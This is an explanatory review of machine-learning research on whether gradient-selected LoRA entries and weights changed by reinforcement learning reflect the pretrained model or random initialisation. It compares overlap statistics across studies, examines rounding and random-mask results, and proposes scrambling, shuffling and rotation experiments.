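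LoRA scores are spread much more widely. For Qwen2.5-3B, Sehanobish and Lovering show that Ŝ spans about four orders of magnitude and F̂ about ten. The cut-off for the top 10,000 entries is far out in the tail, with only about one entry in 3,300 above it. In BERT, most surviving networks kept over half of the model, so the cut-off was in a much more crowded part of the ranking.

A wide spread increases agreement on rows more than on entries, because the random initialisation of A still determines which entries in a row score highest.

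The BERT study also found a smaller group of heads and feed-forward blocks that survived under all five seeds. On most tasks, this group contained about 10 to 26 per cent of the model's weights.

### Weights that change in reinforcement learning

LoRA and BERT fine-tuning both add random weights to the base model. Mukherjee and colleagues studied full fine-tuning, which adds none, so their results show how much two runs can disagree even without random initialisation. They compared the weights that had changed by the end of training rather than the weights with the highest gradient scores.

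In the first two comparisons below, both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. Both were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The starting weights were therefore identical, although Mukherjee and colleagues write that the sets overlap "despite changes in initialization". The seed could affect only the training, mainly through the order of the data.

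| What differed | Weights changed in each run | Overlap, as a share of each set | Chance level | Correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Seed | 36.7% and 36.7% | 60.5% and 60.6% | 36.7% and 36.7% | 0.38 |
| Training data | 36.7% and 14.6% | 26.7% and 67.1% | 14.6% and 36.7% | 0.26 |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9% and 23.0% | 59.1% and 33.2% | 23.0% and 12.9% | 0.33 |

The correlation is calculated from their figures and compares which weights changed in the two runs. For sets of equal size, it equals the corrected overlap. When the sets differ in size, it can't reach 1, because the larger set must contain weights that the smaller one lacks. The highest possible correlation is 0.54 for the change of data and 0.70 for the change of seed, data and algorithm. Both results are a little under half of these maximums, compared with 38 per cent for the change of seed alone.

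Changing the data or the algorithm therefore seems to reduce agreement only slightly more than changing the seed does. The evidence is limited, since each row of the table compares a single pair of runs. The last comparison also used a different starting model, and it was between DPO and PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method that samples the model's own answers and rewards their individual steps.

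Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model contains a partly transferable structure that recurs across training runs. The BERT study reached nearly the opposite conclusion from kappas of up to 0.32, only slightly below the 0.38 here. The two papers differ mainly in what they compare the result with. Mukherjee and colleagues compare agreement with chance, which it clearly exceeds, while the BERT study looks for essentially the same set across seeds, which neither paper finds.

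For the LoRA test, the result means that two sets can differ after training for reasons other than a fresh draw of A. If an experimenter trained twice with a different draw of A each time and found a corrected overlap of 0.38, the random order of the data might have caused all the disagreement.

### Number precision and the set of changed weights

Whether a weight counts as changed depends on the tolerance used. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two values as equal if they differ by no more than 10⁻⁵, and also report how many weights changed at stricter tolerances.

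| Model and training method | Changed, tolerance 10⁻⁸ | Changed, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | Changed, tolerance 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 24.0% | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B, PPO | 47.6% | 46.8% | 19.2% |
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 28.2% | 26.9% | 4.0% |

PPO is an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, and KTO is a preference method that needs only a good or bad label for each answer. Changing the tolerance shrinks the set to about a seventh of its size for the KTO model but makes almost no difference for the GRPO model. Mukherjee and colleagues don't report how the overlaps between runs depend on the tolerance.

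The models store their weights in bfloat16, which has about two to three significant decimal digits, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. The gap is about 0.00012 near 0.02 and about 0.000015 near 0.003. Rounding hides any movement smaller than half the gap, so a weight near 0.02 has to move eight times as far as one near 0.003 before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which Mukherjee and colleagues used in some runs, an optimiser such as Adam would need roughly 120 steps in the same direction to move the larger weight by half its gap.

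For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring values are less than 10⁻⁵ apart. A tolerance of 10⁻⁵ is too coarse to register a one-step change in these weights, which explains why the counts barely move between tolerances of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ and then drop at 10⁻⁵ for some models.

If small weights register a change more easily, two runs could agree for a reason that has little to do with the task. Each weight's size comes from the starting model and is the same in both runs, so both will tend to register changes in the same small weights. Suppose, as an invented example, that each weight in the smaller half had a 66 per cent chance of registering a change and each weight in the larger half had a 7 per cent chance. Two otherwise unrelated runs would then overlap by about 60 per cent, almost exactly as observed.

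Rounding leaves most weights unchanged only when the updates are small. The supervised fine-tuning runs that Mukherjee and colleagues examined left only 6 to 15 per cent of weights unchanged. DPO left only 7 to 8 per cent unchanged when the training data were unlike the model's own answers. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the small number of changed weights in other runs mainly to training on data close to what the model would already produce. They found that removing a penalty for drifting from the original model made almost no difference, with 68.8 per cent of weights unchanged without it and 69.8 per cent with it.

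They also found that the changes to each weight matrix had nearly full rank, at over 99 per cent of the maximum. This doesn't rule out rounding either, because deleting scattered small changes from a low-rank update would normally leave a matrix of much higher rank.

A chance level matched by weight size would help show whether rounding explains the overlap. An experimenter could sort the starting weights into narrow size ranges, then draw random sets containing as many weights from each range as changed in the real runs. Any overlap above that level would need an explanation other than rounding. Comparing 32-bit copies of the weights would be a more direct test, if the training software kept them.

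### Layer rankings in alignment training

Agreement is higher for whole layers. *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment* (Shi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) ranked layers by how much the model's performance depends on the changes that training made to them. A "layer" here is a single weight matrix in one block of the network, and the two main models each had 225. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter until the loss settled, then froze it. They multiplied each layer's change by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, and used gradient descent to find the numbers that gave the lowest loss. A layer with a high number counted as important.

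They compared the top 75 per cent of layers using the Jaccard index. Two random sets of that size would already have a Jaccard index of 0.60. The table gives their results as overlap and corrected overlap.

| Comparison | Jaccard index | Overlap | Corrected overlap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chance | 0.60 | 75% | 0 |
| Different seeds | 0.91–0.92 | 95–96% | 0.81–0.83 |
| Different alignment datasets | 0.89–0.93 | 94–96% | 0.77–0.85 |
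| LoRA and full fine-tuning, same dataset | 0.80–0.86 | 89–92% | 0.56–0.70 |
| Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B | 0.70 | 82% | 0.29 |
| After 1% of training and at the end | 0.69 | 82% | 0.27 |

After the correction, agreement across seeds and datasets is still high, but agreement in the last two rows looks much weaker than it does from the Jaccard indices alone. The Jaccard index between Llama and Mistral is only 0.10 above chance, though Shi and colleagues describe the overlap as significant. They did find that a ranking from one model could be useful for training the other.

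The seed comparison may not have used a fresh A. The paper describes the seeds as seeds for the mask, the set of adjustable numbers, and doesn't state whether the researchers also retrained the adapter. If they didn't, all three runs scored the same trained adapter, and the high agreement shows only that the search for those numbers is reliable. A further test of robustness to initialisation changed the starting values of the importance scores rather than A.

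The comparison with full fine-tuning is more useful, because full fine-tuning has no A. If the draw of A largely determined which layers appeared important, the LoRA ranking would be unlikely to match the full fine-tuning ranking. The corrected overlap of 0.56 to 0.70 therefore limits how much the draw can affect the ranking of layers. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from other differences between the methods, such as LoRA's restriction of each layer's change to a low rank.

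Most of the agreement on layers appears only after some training. A quarter of the way through training, the ranking had a Jaccard index of 0.91 with the final ranking, or a corrected overlap of 0.81, compared with 0.27 after the first 1 per cent. Sehanobish and Lovering score their entries before training begins, so their scores may not have the stability that Shi and colleagues found later in training.

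## Whether the stable weights are the ones training needs

Weights are stable if they rank among the most important in every run, and necessary if training fails when they are frozen. Measuring how much the top-ranked weights overlap between runs can test whether they are stable, but not whether they are necessary.

Weights can be stable across runs without being the ones training needs. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined a network's principal weights, the positions with the largest values in a low-rank approximation of W. This set depends only on W, so it is the same for every seed and dataset. Restricting reinforcement learning to these weights markedly reduced performance, while training only small weights outside the set closely tracked full training.

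The entries that training needs can also change from one draw of A to the next. In the invented adapter with three rows and two columns, the top two entries were in column 2 under the original A and in column 1 under a fresh draw. If training could update only two entries, the best choice would differ between the draws.

A set of weights may also be sufficient, meaning that training it alone works as well as training all the weights. A sufficient set isn't always necessary, because many different sets may each be sufficient.

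### Placement under supervised fine-tuning

Sehanobish and Lovering tested sufficiency by training only k entries of B, chosen either by score or at random from the whole adapter. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The Alpaca rows are averages over seven general benchmarks and five seeds.

| Training | Model | k | Base | Random | Ŝ | F̂ | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT, Alpaca | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50,000 | 53.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 62.1 | 62.4 |
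| SFT, Alpaca | Qwen2.5-3B | 50,000 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 66.7 |
| SFT, Alpaca | Qwen2.5-7B | 100,000 | 70.9 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| SFT, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5,000 | 9.5 | 13.2 | 64.3 | 62.2 | 61.4 |
| SFT, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-3B | 5,000 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| SFT, GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 5,000 | 37.6 | 78.2 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| GRPO, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10,000 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 64.2 | 63.2 | 62.8 |
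| GRPO, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-3B | 10,000 | 62.1 | 62.3 | 70.6 | 73.6 | 71.9 |
| GRPO, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 50,000 | 79.3 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 87.6 |
| GRPO, MATH | Qwen2.5-7B | 50,000 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 74.8 | 76.0 | 74.6 |
| GRPO, MATH | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 50,000 | 43.6 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

They conclude that placement matters little under SFT. For the smallest model on Alpaca, the random set gained 8.6 points, compared with 9.4 for full LoRA. The random sets also scored close to full LoRA on the two larger models, but SFT had little effect on those models. Full LoRA gained only 1.1 points on the 3-billion-parameter model, and the random set gained 0.2.

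The Alpaca runs also used different values of α, the constant in LoRA's scaling of BA by α/r. It was 32 for the random sets and 1,024 for the selected ones, so the same change to an entry had 32 times as much effect on the network in a selected set. This probably handicapped the random sets, and it could account for the small gaps on the larger models. In a separate test of several budgets, also described as Alpaca training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, random placement scored 55 to 56 per cent at every budget. Sehanobish and Lovering attribute these low scores to a collapse on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and one of the seven benchmarks. They don't explain why there was no such collapse in the runs that averaged 61.6, where random placement scored 59.1 on MMLU and full LoRA scored 59.9.

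On GSM8K, random placement can fail under SFT too. With 5,000 entries, the random set gained 3.7 points on the smallest model, while the selected sets gained more than 50. But on Qwen3-4B, random placement came within about three points of full LoRA. Even within SFT, the effect of placement varies with the model, the task and the budget.

Random sets perform better when they contain more entries. When the smallest model was trained on OpenHermes, another instruction dataset, random sets scored 55.6 per cent with 1,000 entries and 61.6 per cent with 100,000, and they matched full LoRA with 500,000.

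### Placement under GRPO

With GRPO, random placement left all the Qwen models within two points of their starting scores, while the selected sets scored close to full LoRA or above it. One of the largest contrasts is on MATH with the 3-billion-parameter model, where the score rose by 0.4 points with 50,000 random entries and by 11.8 with 1,000 entries selected by F̂.

Random placement doesn't always fail under GRPO. The exception is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose random set scored within a point of full LoRA on MATH. This model was already instruction-tuned, and its runs also used a different learning rate, α and loss.

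The reported GRPO results don't include the spread across seeds. For MATH, Sehanobish and Lovering evaluated a checkpoint every 200 steps on the test problems and reported the best score. Choosing the best of ten checkpoints can raise a score by a point or two, which may explain the small gains from random placement but not the gains of 20 points or more from the selected sets on the largest model.

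The paper reports the smallest model's base score on GSM8K as 9.5 per cent in the main GRPO results but 44.5 per cent in the appendix on random placement. If 9.5 is the right comparison, training with random placement had almost no effect. If 44.5 is right, it destroyed most of the model's ability, which would fit the appendix's description of a collapse into "degenerate outputs".

The first reading seems more likely, because all five random configurations scored between 9.3 and 9.8, almost exactly the lower base score. On MATH, random training also hardly changed the same model's token predictions. Their KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) from the base model was 0.004, compared with about 0.3 for the selected sets.

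The higher figure may come from a different prompt or way of extracting the answer. GRPO on GSM8K rewarded a correct answer only if it followed a particular marker, so some of the rise from 9.5 to 64.2 could come from learning the answer format rather than from better arithmetic. Training the selected entries would still have taught the model something that training the random ones did not, but the gain in mathematical ability could be closer to 20 points than 55.

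### Gradient alignment as an explanation

Sehanobish and Lovering attribute the contrast to how gradients add up over training. A weight's total movement is the sum of many small steps. If successive gradients are similar, almost any weight moves steadily in a useful direction. If they are nearly unrelated, most weights drift back and forth, and only those whose gradients keep the same sign move far. On this account, choosing weights by score picks out the ones that move far, while a random set mostly misses them.

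Their gradient measurements on MATH fit this account, since successive gradients were closely aligned under SFT and nearly perpendicular under GRPO. The share of the gradient that remains when the steps are added together was 0.81 to 0.93 for SFT and 0.18 to 0.28 for GRPO.

They also built a small artificial network where they controlled the signal. When useful changes were spread over all entries, random and selected sets did equally well. When only 5 per cent of the entries had large target values and the gradients were noisy, a selected set with 2 per cent of the entries nearly matched full LoRA, while random sets barely improved even with half of the entries. This shows that the mechanism can produce a gap between selected and random sets. But they built the sparse target into the network, so the experiment can't show that GRPO on a real model has a sparse target.

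Two GSM8K results don't fit the account. SFT gradients for the smallest model had a cosine similarity of 0.87 between steps, and 93 per cent of the signal survived, yet the model learned very little with 5,000 random entries. GRPO gradients for the largest model had a similarity of 0.41, and 78 per cent of the signal survived, yet that model learned almost nothing with 50,000 random entries. If alignment were the main factor, random placement should have worked in the first case and at least partly in the second.

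The success of F̂ is also hard to explain this way, because it does about as well as Ŝ under GRPO without penalising gradients that change sign. Both scores come from the supervised loss, so neither measures whether an entry's gradient is consistent under GRPO. Sehanobish and Lovering suggest that the scores may perform similarly because they favour the same modules.

Gradient size is another possible explanation. The optimiser, AdamW, moves each entry by at most about the learning rate per step, however large its gradient. Early in training, each step therefore lowers the loss by roughly the learning rate times the sum of the trained entries' absolute gradients. The top 0.05 per cent of entries have 160 to 300 times as much squared gradient as a random set of the same size, so their gradients are typically about 13 to 17 times as large. A random set would therefore start learning much more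 slowly even if every gradient were steady.

Sehanobish and Lovering varied α from 32 to 4,096 to test whether random placement needed larger updates. No setting helped, and they conclude that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale. But the selected sets used an α of 1,024, so the largest value gave the random sets only four times the selected sets' scale, which is less than the difference in gradient size. Sehanobish and Lovering also don't report varying the learning rate. However, slower learning alone should have produced some improvement over 2,000 steps, and none appeared. Gradient size and gradient noise may both contribute to the failure.

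### The knockout test

The placement runs train a few entries from zero, whereas a knockout test shows which entries matter in an adapter that has already been trained in full. Sehanobish and Lovering set the highest-scoring entries of B to zero and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from zeroing the same number of random entries. They zeroed between 0.1 and 75 per cent of B, without retraining.

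| Model and task | Gain from full LoRA | Largest extra loss, F̂ | Largest extra loss, Ŝ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 13.4 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 9.8 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 21.6 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 5.7 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

All figures are percentage points. High-scoring entries mattered more than random ones in all four cases, which is good evidence that the scores help predict which entries matter in the trained adapter. The comparison used only one random order, so the smallest gaps are less certain.

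The test is weaker evidence about the small sets used for placement. The largest extra loss for Ŝ on the 7-billion-parameter model with MATH came when three quarters of B was zero. At rank 8, the rank used in the GRPO runs on this model, three quarters of B is about 8 million entries, more than 150 times the 50,000 in the placement test. The extra loss at that level depends on the ranking of millions of entries, not only the top few thousand.

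Zeroing entries after training also can't show that training needed them, because the adapter might have used other entries if these had been frozen from the start. A test of necessity would freeze the selected set and train the rest of B. If accuracy still reached the full-LoRA level, the set would be sufficient but not necessary. Sehanobish and Lovering don't report such a run.

Their measurements of unrestricted training suggest that it would succeed, at least under SFT, where the top 10,000 entries had only 0.24 to 0.46 times the squared movement of a random set. Under GRPO, they had 1.35 to 2.05 times the random set's movement. But even at twice the average, the 10,000 entries account for only about 0.1 per cent of the total squared movement in the smallest model's B. Movement alone doesn't show how much each entry contributes to accuracy, however.

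### The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis

The best evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't need one particular set of weights comes from Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*. They drew 20 random masks, each containing 1 per cent of a model's weights, and for each mask used GRPO to train only the weights in it. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics and smaller Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and a name-sorting task. Nearly all the masks matched or beat full fine-tuning.

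The name alludes to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains small subnetworks that can match its performance when trained alone. Adewuyi and colleagues argue that pretrained models contain a vast number of such subnetworks for reinforcement learning.

The masks had an average Jaccard index of about 0.005, equivalent to an overlap of 1 per cent, which is the chance level for sets of that size. The important finding is that almost any mask worked. Each mask left about 99 per cent of any privileged set of weights frozen, so training can't have needed most of that set.

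Weights can change in several training runs without being necessary for learning. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement-learning runs from one 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the block they examined, the sets of changed weights had Jaccard indices of 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) instead describes such models as taking random shortcuts through the space of possible weights. If the overlap Zhu and colleagues found also occurs in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the masks froze nearly all of the weights that repeatedly change, and the model still learned.

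The very different budgets may explain why this result seems to contradict the failure of random placement in LoRA. The table gives the results for random sets in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Study | Trained entries | Share of model | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Adewuyi and colleagues | 15 million | 1% | 10⁻⁴ | Matches or beats full training |
| Adewuyi and colleagues | 770,000 | 0.05% | 10⁻³ | Matches it or falls slightly short |
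| Adewuyi and colleagues | 150,000 | 0.01% | 4 × 10⁻³ | Much worse |
| Adewuyi and colleagues | 15,000 | 0.001% | 10⁻² | Collapses |
| Sehanobish and Lovering | 10,000 | 0.0007% | 10⁻⁶ | No gain |

Random selection fails in both studies when about 10,000 weights are trained. At 770,000 or more, it works in one study and was not tested in the other, so the results don't directly conflict. Adewuyi and colleagues conclude that performance depends mainly on how many weights are trained rather than which ones, but they never compared random and gradient-selected masks at the budgets where random masks fail.

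The counts also refer to different things. Adewuyi and colleagues trained individual weights of W. In LoRA, changing one entry of B shifts a whole row of W along a random direction, so changing 10,000 entries in different rows would alter about 15 million weights, though in only 10,000 independent ways. Training can also succeed with far fewer values. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model of about 8 billion weights to 91 per cent on GSM8K by training only 13 numbers. They used another parameterisation, and according to Sehanobish and Lovering the model had already been instruction-tuned. The number of trained values therefore can't by itself explain why training 10,000 random entries of B fails.

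The learning rates also limited how far the weights could move. With α/r at 32, one step in an entry of B can move its row of W by about 0.000045. A weight in the smallest random masks could move by 0.01 per step, about 200 times as far. Over the full runs, 2,000 steps for B and 100 for the masks, a masked weight could still move about 11 times as far. Adewuyi and colleagues found that smaller masks need higher learning rates, so random entries of B might also need a higher rate than they received. But a higher rate didn't make their own masks of 15,000 weights work, and they report that collapse became more common as the masks shrank.

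The two papers disagree more about explanations than results. Adewuyi and colleagues argue that each reinforcement-learning step can change the model's behaviour in only a few directions, which almost any large random mask can reach. They estimate an effective rank of 44 from 150 gradients and call it low. Sehanobish and Lovering report effective ranks of 22 to 24 for the smallest model under GRPO and call them high, because the same model's values under SFT are below 3. The papers may define effective rank differently, but they use similar numbers to support opposite expectations about random sets of weights.

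The low-rank argument doesn't predict where random masks stop working. It implies that a mask needs somewhat more than 44 trained weights, but performance falls sharply near 0.01 per cent of the model, or about 49,000 weights in the model tested. The argument also assumes that the important directions are spread evenly over the weights, whereas gradients in B are highly concentrated. Even when a mask contains a good update, training may not find it.

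### Entries, rows or modules

Under GRPO, the selected sets clearly beat random sets of the same size, but this doesn't show that the exact entries matter, because the random and selected sets also differ in where their entries lie. In Qwen2.5-7B, V holds 0.9 per cent of the entries of B, so a random set of 10,000 has about 90 entries in V, while the set selected by Ŝ on GSM8K has about 3,900. Gate and Up together hold 77 per cent of a typical random set and 19 per cent of the selected one.

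Sehanobish and Lovering draw their random entries uniformly from the whole adapter and do not report a random set matched to the selected one by module, layer or row. The 54-point gap on the smallest model could therefore come from which individual entries were selected, from where they are in the adapter, or from both.

Under SFT, choosing which module to train can be enough, without choosing individual entries. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) scored each module by the squared gradient its adapter would receive, averaged over all draws of A. In both models tested, the top module was an early Down matrix, and it was the same across four datasets. An ordinary LoRA adapter on that module alone had 0.7 per cent as many trainable parameters as adapters throughout the network. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the average over six tests from 58.2 to 61.8. The method doesn't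 depend on one draw of A, but it trains about 1.2 million parameters, far more than the sets of 10,000.

Choosing a layer without using gradients works less well. Adewuyi and colleagues also trained only the first or only the last layer with GRPO, and both did worse than a random mask across the network at the same budget. Position alone was therefore not enough to make the first layer a good choice, even though the top-scoring entries of B are mostly in the early layers.

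When Sehanobish and Lovering selected whole rows of B under GRPO, the smallest model reached 33 to 43 per cent on GSM8K with about 10,000 entries in the selected rows, compared with 64 per cent when they selected entries individually. They infer that selecting individual entries is critical, but their comparison also changes the number of rows, because at rank 32 a budget of 10,000 covers only about 312 complete rows, while individual entries can be spread over many more. Row selection was also erratic under SFT. On the smallest model it sometimes beat full LoRA, but on Qwen3-4B training the rows with the highest F̂ gave about 60 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for random entries.

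If the exact entries matter, the claim that the selected set reflects the base model would be weaker. The order of entries within a row depends on the draw of A, so any gain from choosing the right entries in a row would come from fitting the selection to that draw. Two more random sets would help to test whether the exact entries matter. One would keep the number of selected entries in each module of each layer, and the other would keep the number in each row but choose the columns at random. If the first reached about 64 per cent under GRPO, choosing the right modules and layers would be enough. If only the second did, the rows would matter too. If both fell well short, the gain would depend on entries that would change with a new draw of A.

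## Experiments that separate the base model from the initialisation

An experimenter can find out what the selected set depends on by changing A, the data and the base model one at a time and measuring how much of the set stays selected after each change. Sehanobish and Lovering ran parts of this design, but their results aren't directly comparable because they counted individual entries when they perturbed A or changed the data, and only modules and layers when they drew a fresh A.

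### Changing one factor at a time

The design starts from a reference scoring, with one base model, one draw of A and one sample of examples. Three further scorings each change a single factor:

- a fresh A, with the same base model and examples
- new examples, with the same base model and A
- an altered base model, with the same A and examples

Each new set is then compared with the reference set by entry, by row of B and by module. The entry comparison uses the ordinary overlap. The row comparison uses the row overlap already described for fresh draws, which adds up the smaller of the two counts in each row. The module comparison does the same with the counts in each module of each layer.

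The results below are invented. The adapter has rank 32, with 2,000 rows of B in V and 20,000 in O. The reference set has 10,000 entries, 6,000 of them in V. The last line gives the matched chance level, calculated by keeping the number of entries in each module fixed and randomising everything else.

| Change from the reference | Same entries | Same rows | Same modules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fresh A | 18% | 78% | 99% |
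| New examples | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| Scrambled base model | 6% | 48% | 98% |
| Matched chance | 6% | 48% | 100% |

The chance level for rows is high because V has only 2,000 rows and each holds three selected entries on average, so two random sets of entries will often fall in the same rows. Without the chance level for comparison, a row overlap of 48 per cent after scrambling would look like substantial agreement.

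New examples hardly change the selected set, so sampling noise can't explain the other losses of agreement. Drawing a new random A replaces 82 per cent of the entries but keeps far more of the rows than chance would. Scrambling the base model brings the agreement on rows down to chance, so the rows depend on that model's particular weights. The module counts persist even after scrambling. A set drawn uniformly from the whole adapter would match them at only 49 per cent, so the preference for V is real, but it doesn't require anything the model learned. In this example, the claim that the selected set reflects what the base model learned could hold only for rows.

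Before accepting the claim for rows, the experimenter should also score the scrambled model a second time, with a fresh A. A network with random weights may also have some rows with much larger gradients than others, though not the same rows as the trained network. If the sets from the two scorings agree on 78 per cent of their rows, any network with this architecture has uneven rows, and pretraining only affects which rows have the large gradients. If they agree at the chance level, pretraining created the unevenness.

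An entry's gradient is the inner product of a row of G and a row of A, so changing either one can reorder the entries. This means A may still be important even though the entry overlap after scrambling is only 6 per cent. The low overlap only rules out a ranking that A determines by itself, such as a list of A's largest values, because the scramble would leave that ranking unchanged.

### Scrambling the base model

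The scramble comes from research on saliency maps, which are feature attributions for images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the maps for trained image classifiers with those for networks that had the same architecture but random weights. If the two maps are alike, the method can't be explaining what the network learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" re-initialised a network's weights layer by layer, from the output down, until the whole network was random, and separately randomised one layer at a time. The saliency maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer, changed. Those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same even when every layer was random. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced images much like some of these maps.

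For two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but it stayed much higher when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the values. Ŝ also ignores signs, so an experimenter who scrambles a base model should compare the signed gradients of B too, since agreement in size alone may come from the architecture or the inputs.

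For LoRA, there are two ways to scramble W. Shuffling the entries within each matrix destroys their arrangement but keeps their sizes, which partly result from pretraining. Drawing new entries from the distribution used before pretraining also removes the learned sizes. If a preference for V remains after shuffling but disappears with new entries, it could still come from the learned sizes. A preference that remains even with new entries would have to come from the architecture, the data, the loss or the scale of the new weights.

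The embeddings need the same treatment. G depends on each layer's inputs, and the first layer's inputs come directly from the embeddings. If the embeddings keep their trained values, some entries in the first layer may keep high scores for that reason alone. This matters for the Qwen2.5 models because much of their selected set is in the first few layers.

Random weights can also make gradients grow or shrink from one layer to the next, which would shift the selected weights towards one end of the network. Randomising the layers step by step, as Adebayo and colleagues did, would show when the preference for early layers changes. Sehanobish and Lovering don't report scrambling the weights. In their results, the selection favours different layers in Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version, which share an architecture. This suggests that architecture alone doesn't determine which layers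 are favoured.

The outcome of a scramble can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version. A scramble might therefore give different results on GSM8K and on general instructions, so it's worth running on both.

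### Rotating the base model instead

Zhu and colleagues altered a base model without changing its output. In layers 20 and 25 of Qwen3-4B-Base, they rotated V and applied a cancelling rotation to O. In layer 20 they also reordered the attention heads. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning and compared the positions of the weights that changed during training with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in all the others.

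The experimenters conclude that the preference for certain positions comes from the geometry of the pretrained weights. The experiment shows that the positions depend on how the weights are arranged, but reordering the heads moves every weight in them to a new position, so part of the fall in overlap would occur even if training changed the same weights as before. They could have corrected for this by restoring the original order before measuring the overlap.

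The rotation can't be corrected so simply, because it mixes the outputs within each head, so no weight has an exact counterpart. It would do the same in an untrained network, so the test can't separate what the model learned from the effects of its architecture. The test also measures which weights changed during full training rather than their importance scores.

### The matched shuffle

A matched shuffle is a random set of entries with the same number in each layer or row as the selected set, like the sets used to calculate the matched chance level. Training on it tests whether the exact entries matter for performance.

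Researchers who study pruning, the removal of weights to make a network smaller, used the shuffle in this way. Some pruning methods choose which weights to keep before training, when the weights are still random. One of these methods, SNIP, scores each weight by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, a score closely related to Ŝ.

In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested SNIP and two other methods that start training from the initial weights. They kept the number of surviving weights in each layer the same but rearranged their positions at random. The networks trained just as well, and they also did so when the researchers had chosen the weights using images with scrambled pixels and random labels.

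Su and colleagues then replaced the scores with random selection, using a simple rule for how many weights to keep in each layer. With 95 per cent of its weights removed this way, the image classifier VGG19 reached 93.42 per cent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, compared with 93.39 per cent for SNIP and 93.70 per cent for the full network. One method passed their checks, and it used weights from partway through training.

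In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tested four methods that prune a network before training. Shuffling which weights were kept within each layer left accuracy unchanged or improved it, so the methods had chosen a useful fraction of weights to keep in each layer, but their choice of individual weights didn't help. Shuffling did reduce accuracy when the researchers pruned the smallest weights after training, and when they applied SNIP, one of the four methods, to a partly trained network.

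Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, offer an explanation. They found that shuffling barely changed the distribution of the surviving weights in each layer. When a layer's weights are all random draws from one distribution, different selections of them have much the same distribution.

*Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) searches for a good subnetwork instead of ranking weights by a simple score. On CIFAR-10, its subnetworks consistently beat shuffled versions of themselves, especially when few weights remained. Methods that prune early can therefore identify useful individual weights, although the older scores didn't.

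These results are a reason for caution about LoRA, but they may not carry over to it. A is random, as the weights were in the pruning studies, but W is already trained. W could make particular rows useful, in which case a shuffle within each layer would lower accuracy. A shuffle within rows could also lower accuracy, but only because the selected entries suit this particular A.

The shuffle has to preserve the number of selected weights in each layer. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) compares this with an "even" shuffle, which selects the same proportion of weights in every layer. An even shuffle of the set for Qwen2.5-7B would move most of it out of the first five layers, so any loss of accuracy could come from the change of layers. Zhu and colleagues also tested a random mask with the same number of weights in each layer as their mask of small or non-principal weights.

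### Ranking rows without A

Anyone who wants to know which rows the base model favours can remove A from the score altogether. While B is zero, the gradient of the entry in row i and column j is the sum of GᵢₘAⱼₘ over all inputs m. Squaring this sum gives squared terms and cross terms. The entries of A are independent with mean zero, so the cross terms average to zero over many draws. Each squared term averages to Gᵢₘ² times the variance of A's entries, which is 2/d. Adding them up gives

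average squared gradient = (2/d) × ‖Gᵢ‖²

The column number j no longer appears, so only the rows are ranked. Unlike the earlier formula for Ŝ, this result doesn't require a normal distribution, only independent entries with mean zero and equal variance.

Suppose G has two rows, (3, 4) and (0, 2). Their squared lengths are 25 and 4, so the top row ranks first on average over random draws of A. But if the row drawn for A is (0.8, −0.6), the two gradients are 0 and −1.2, and the bottom row ranks first.

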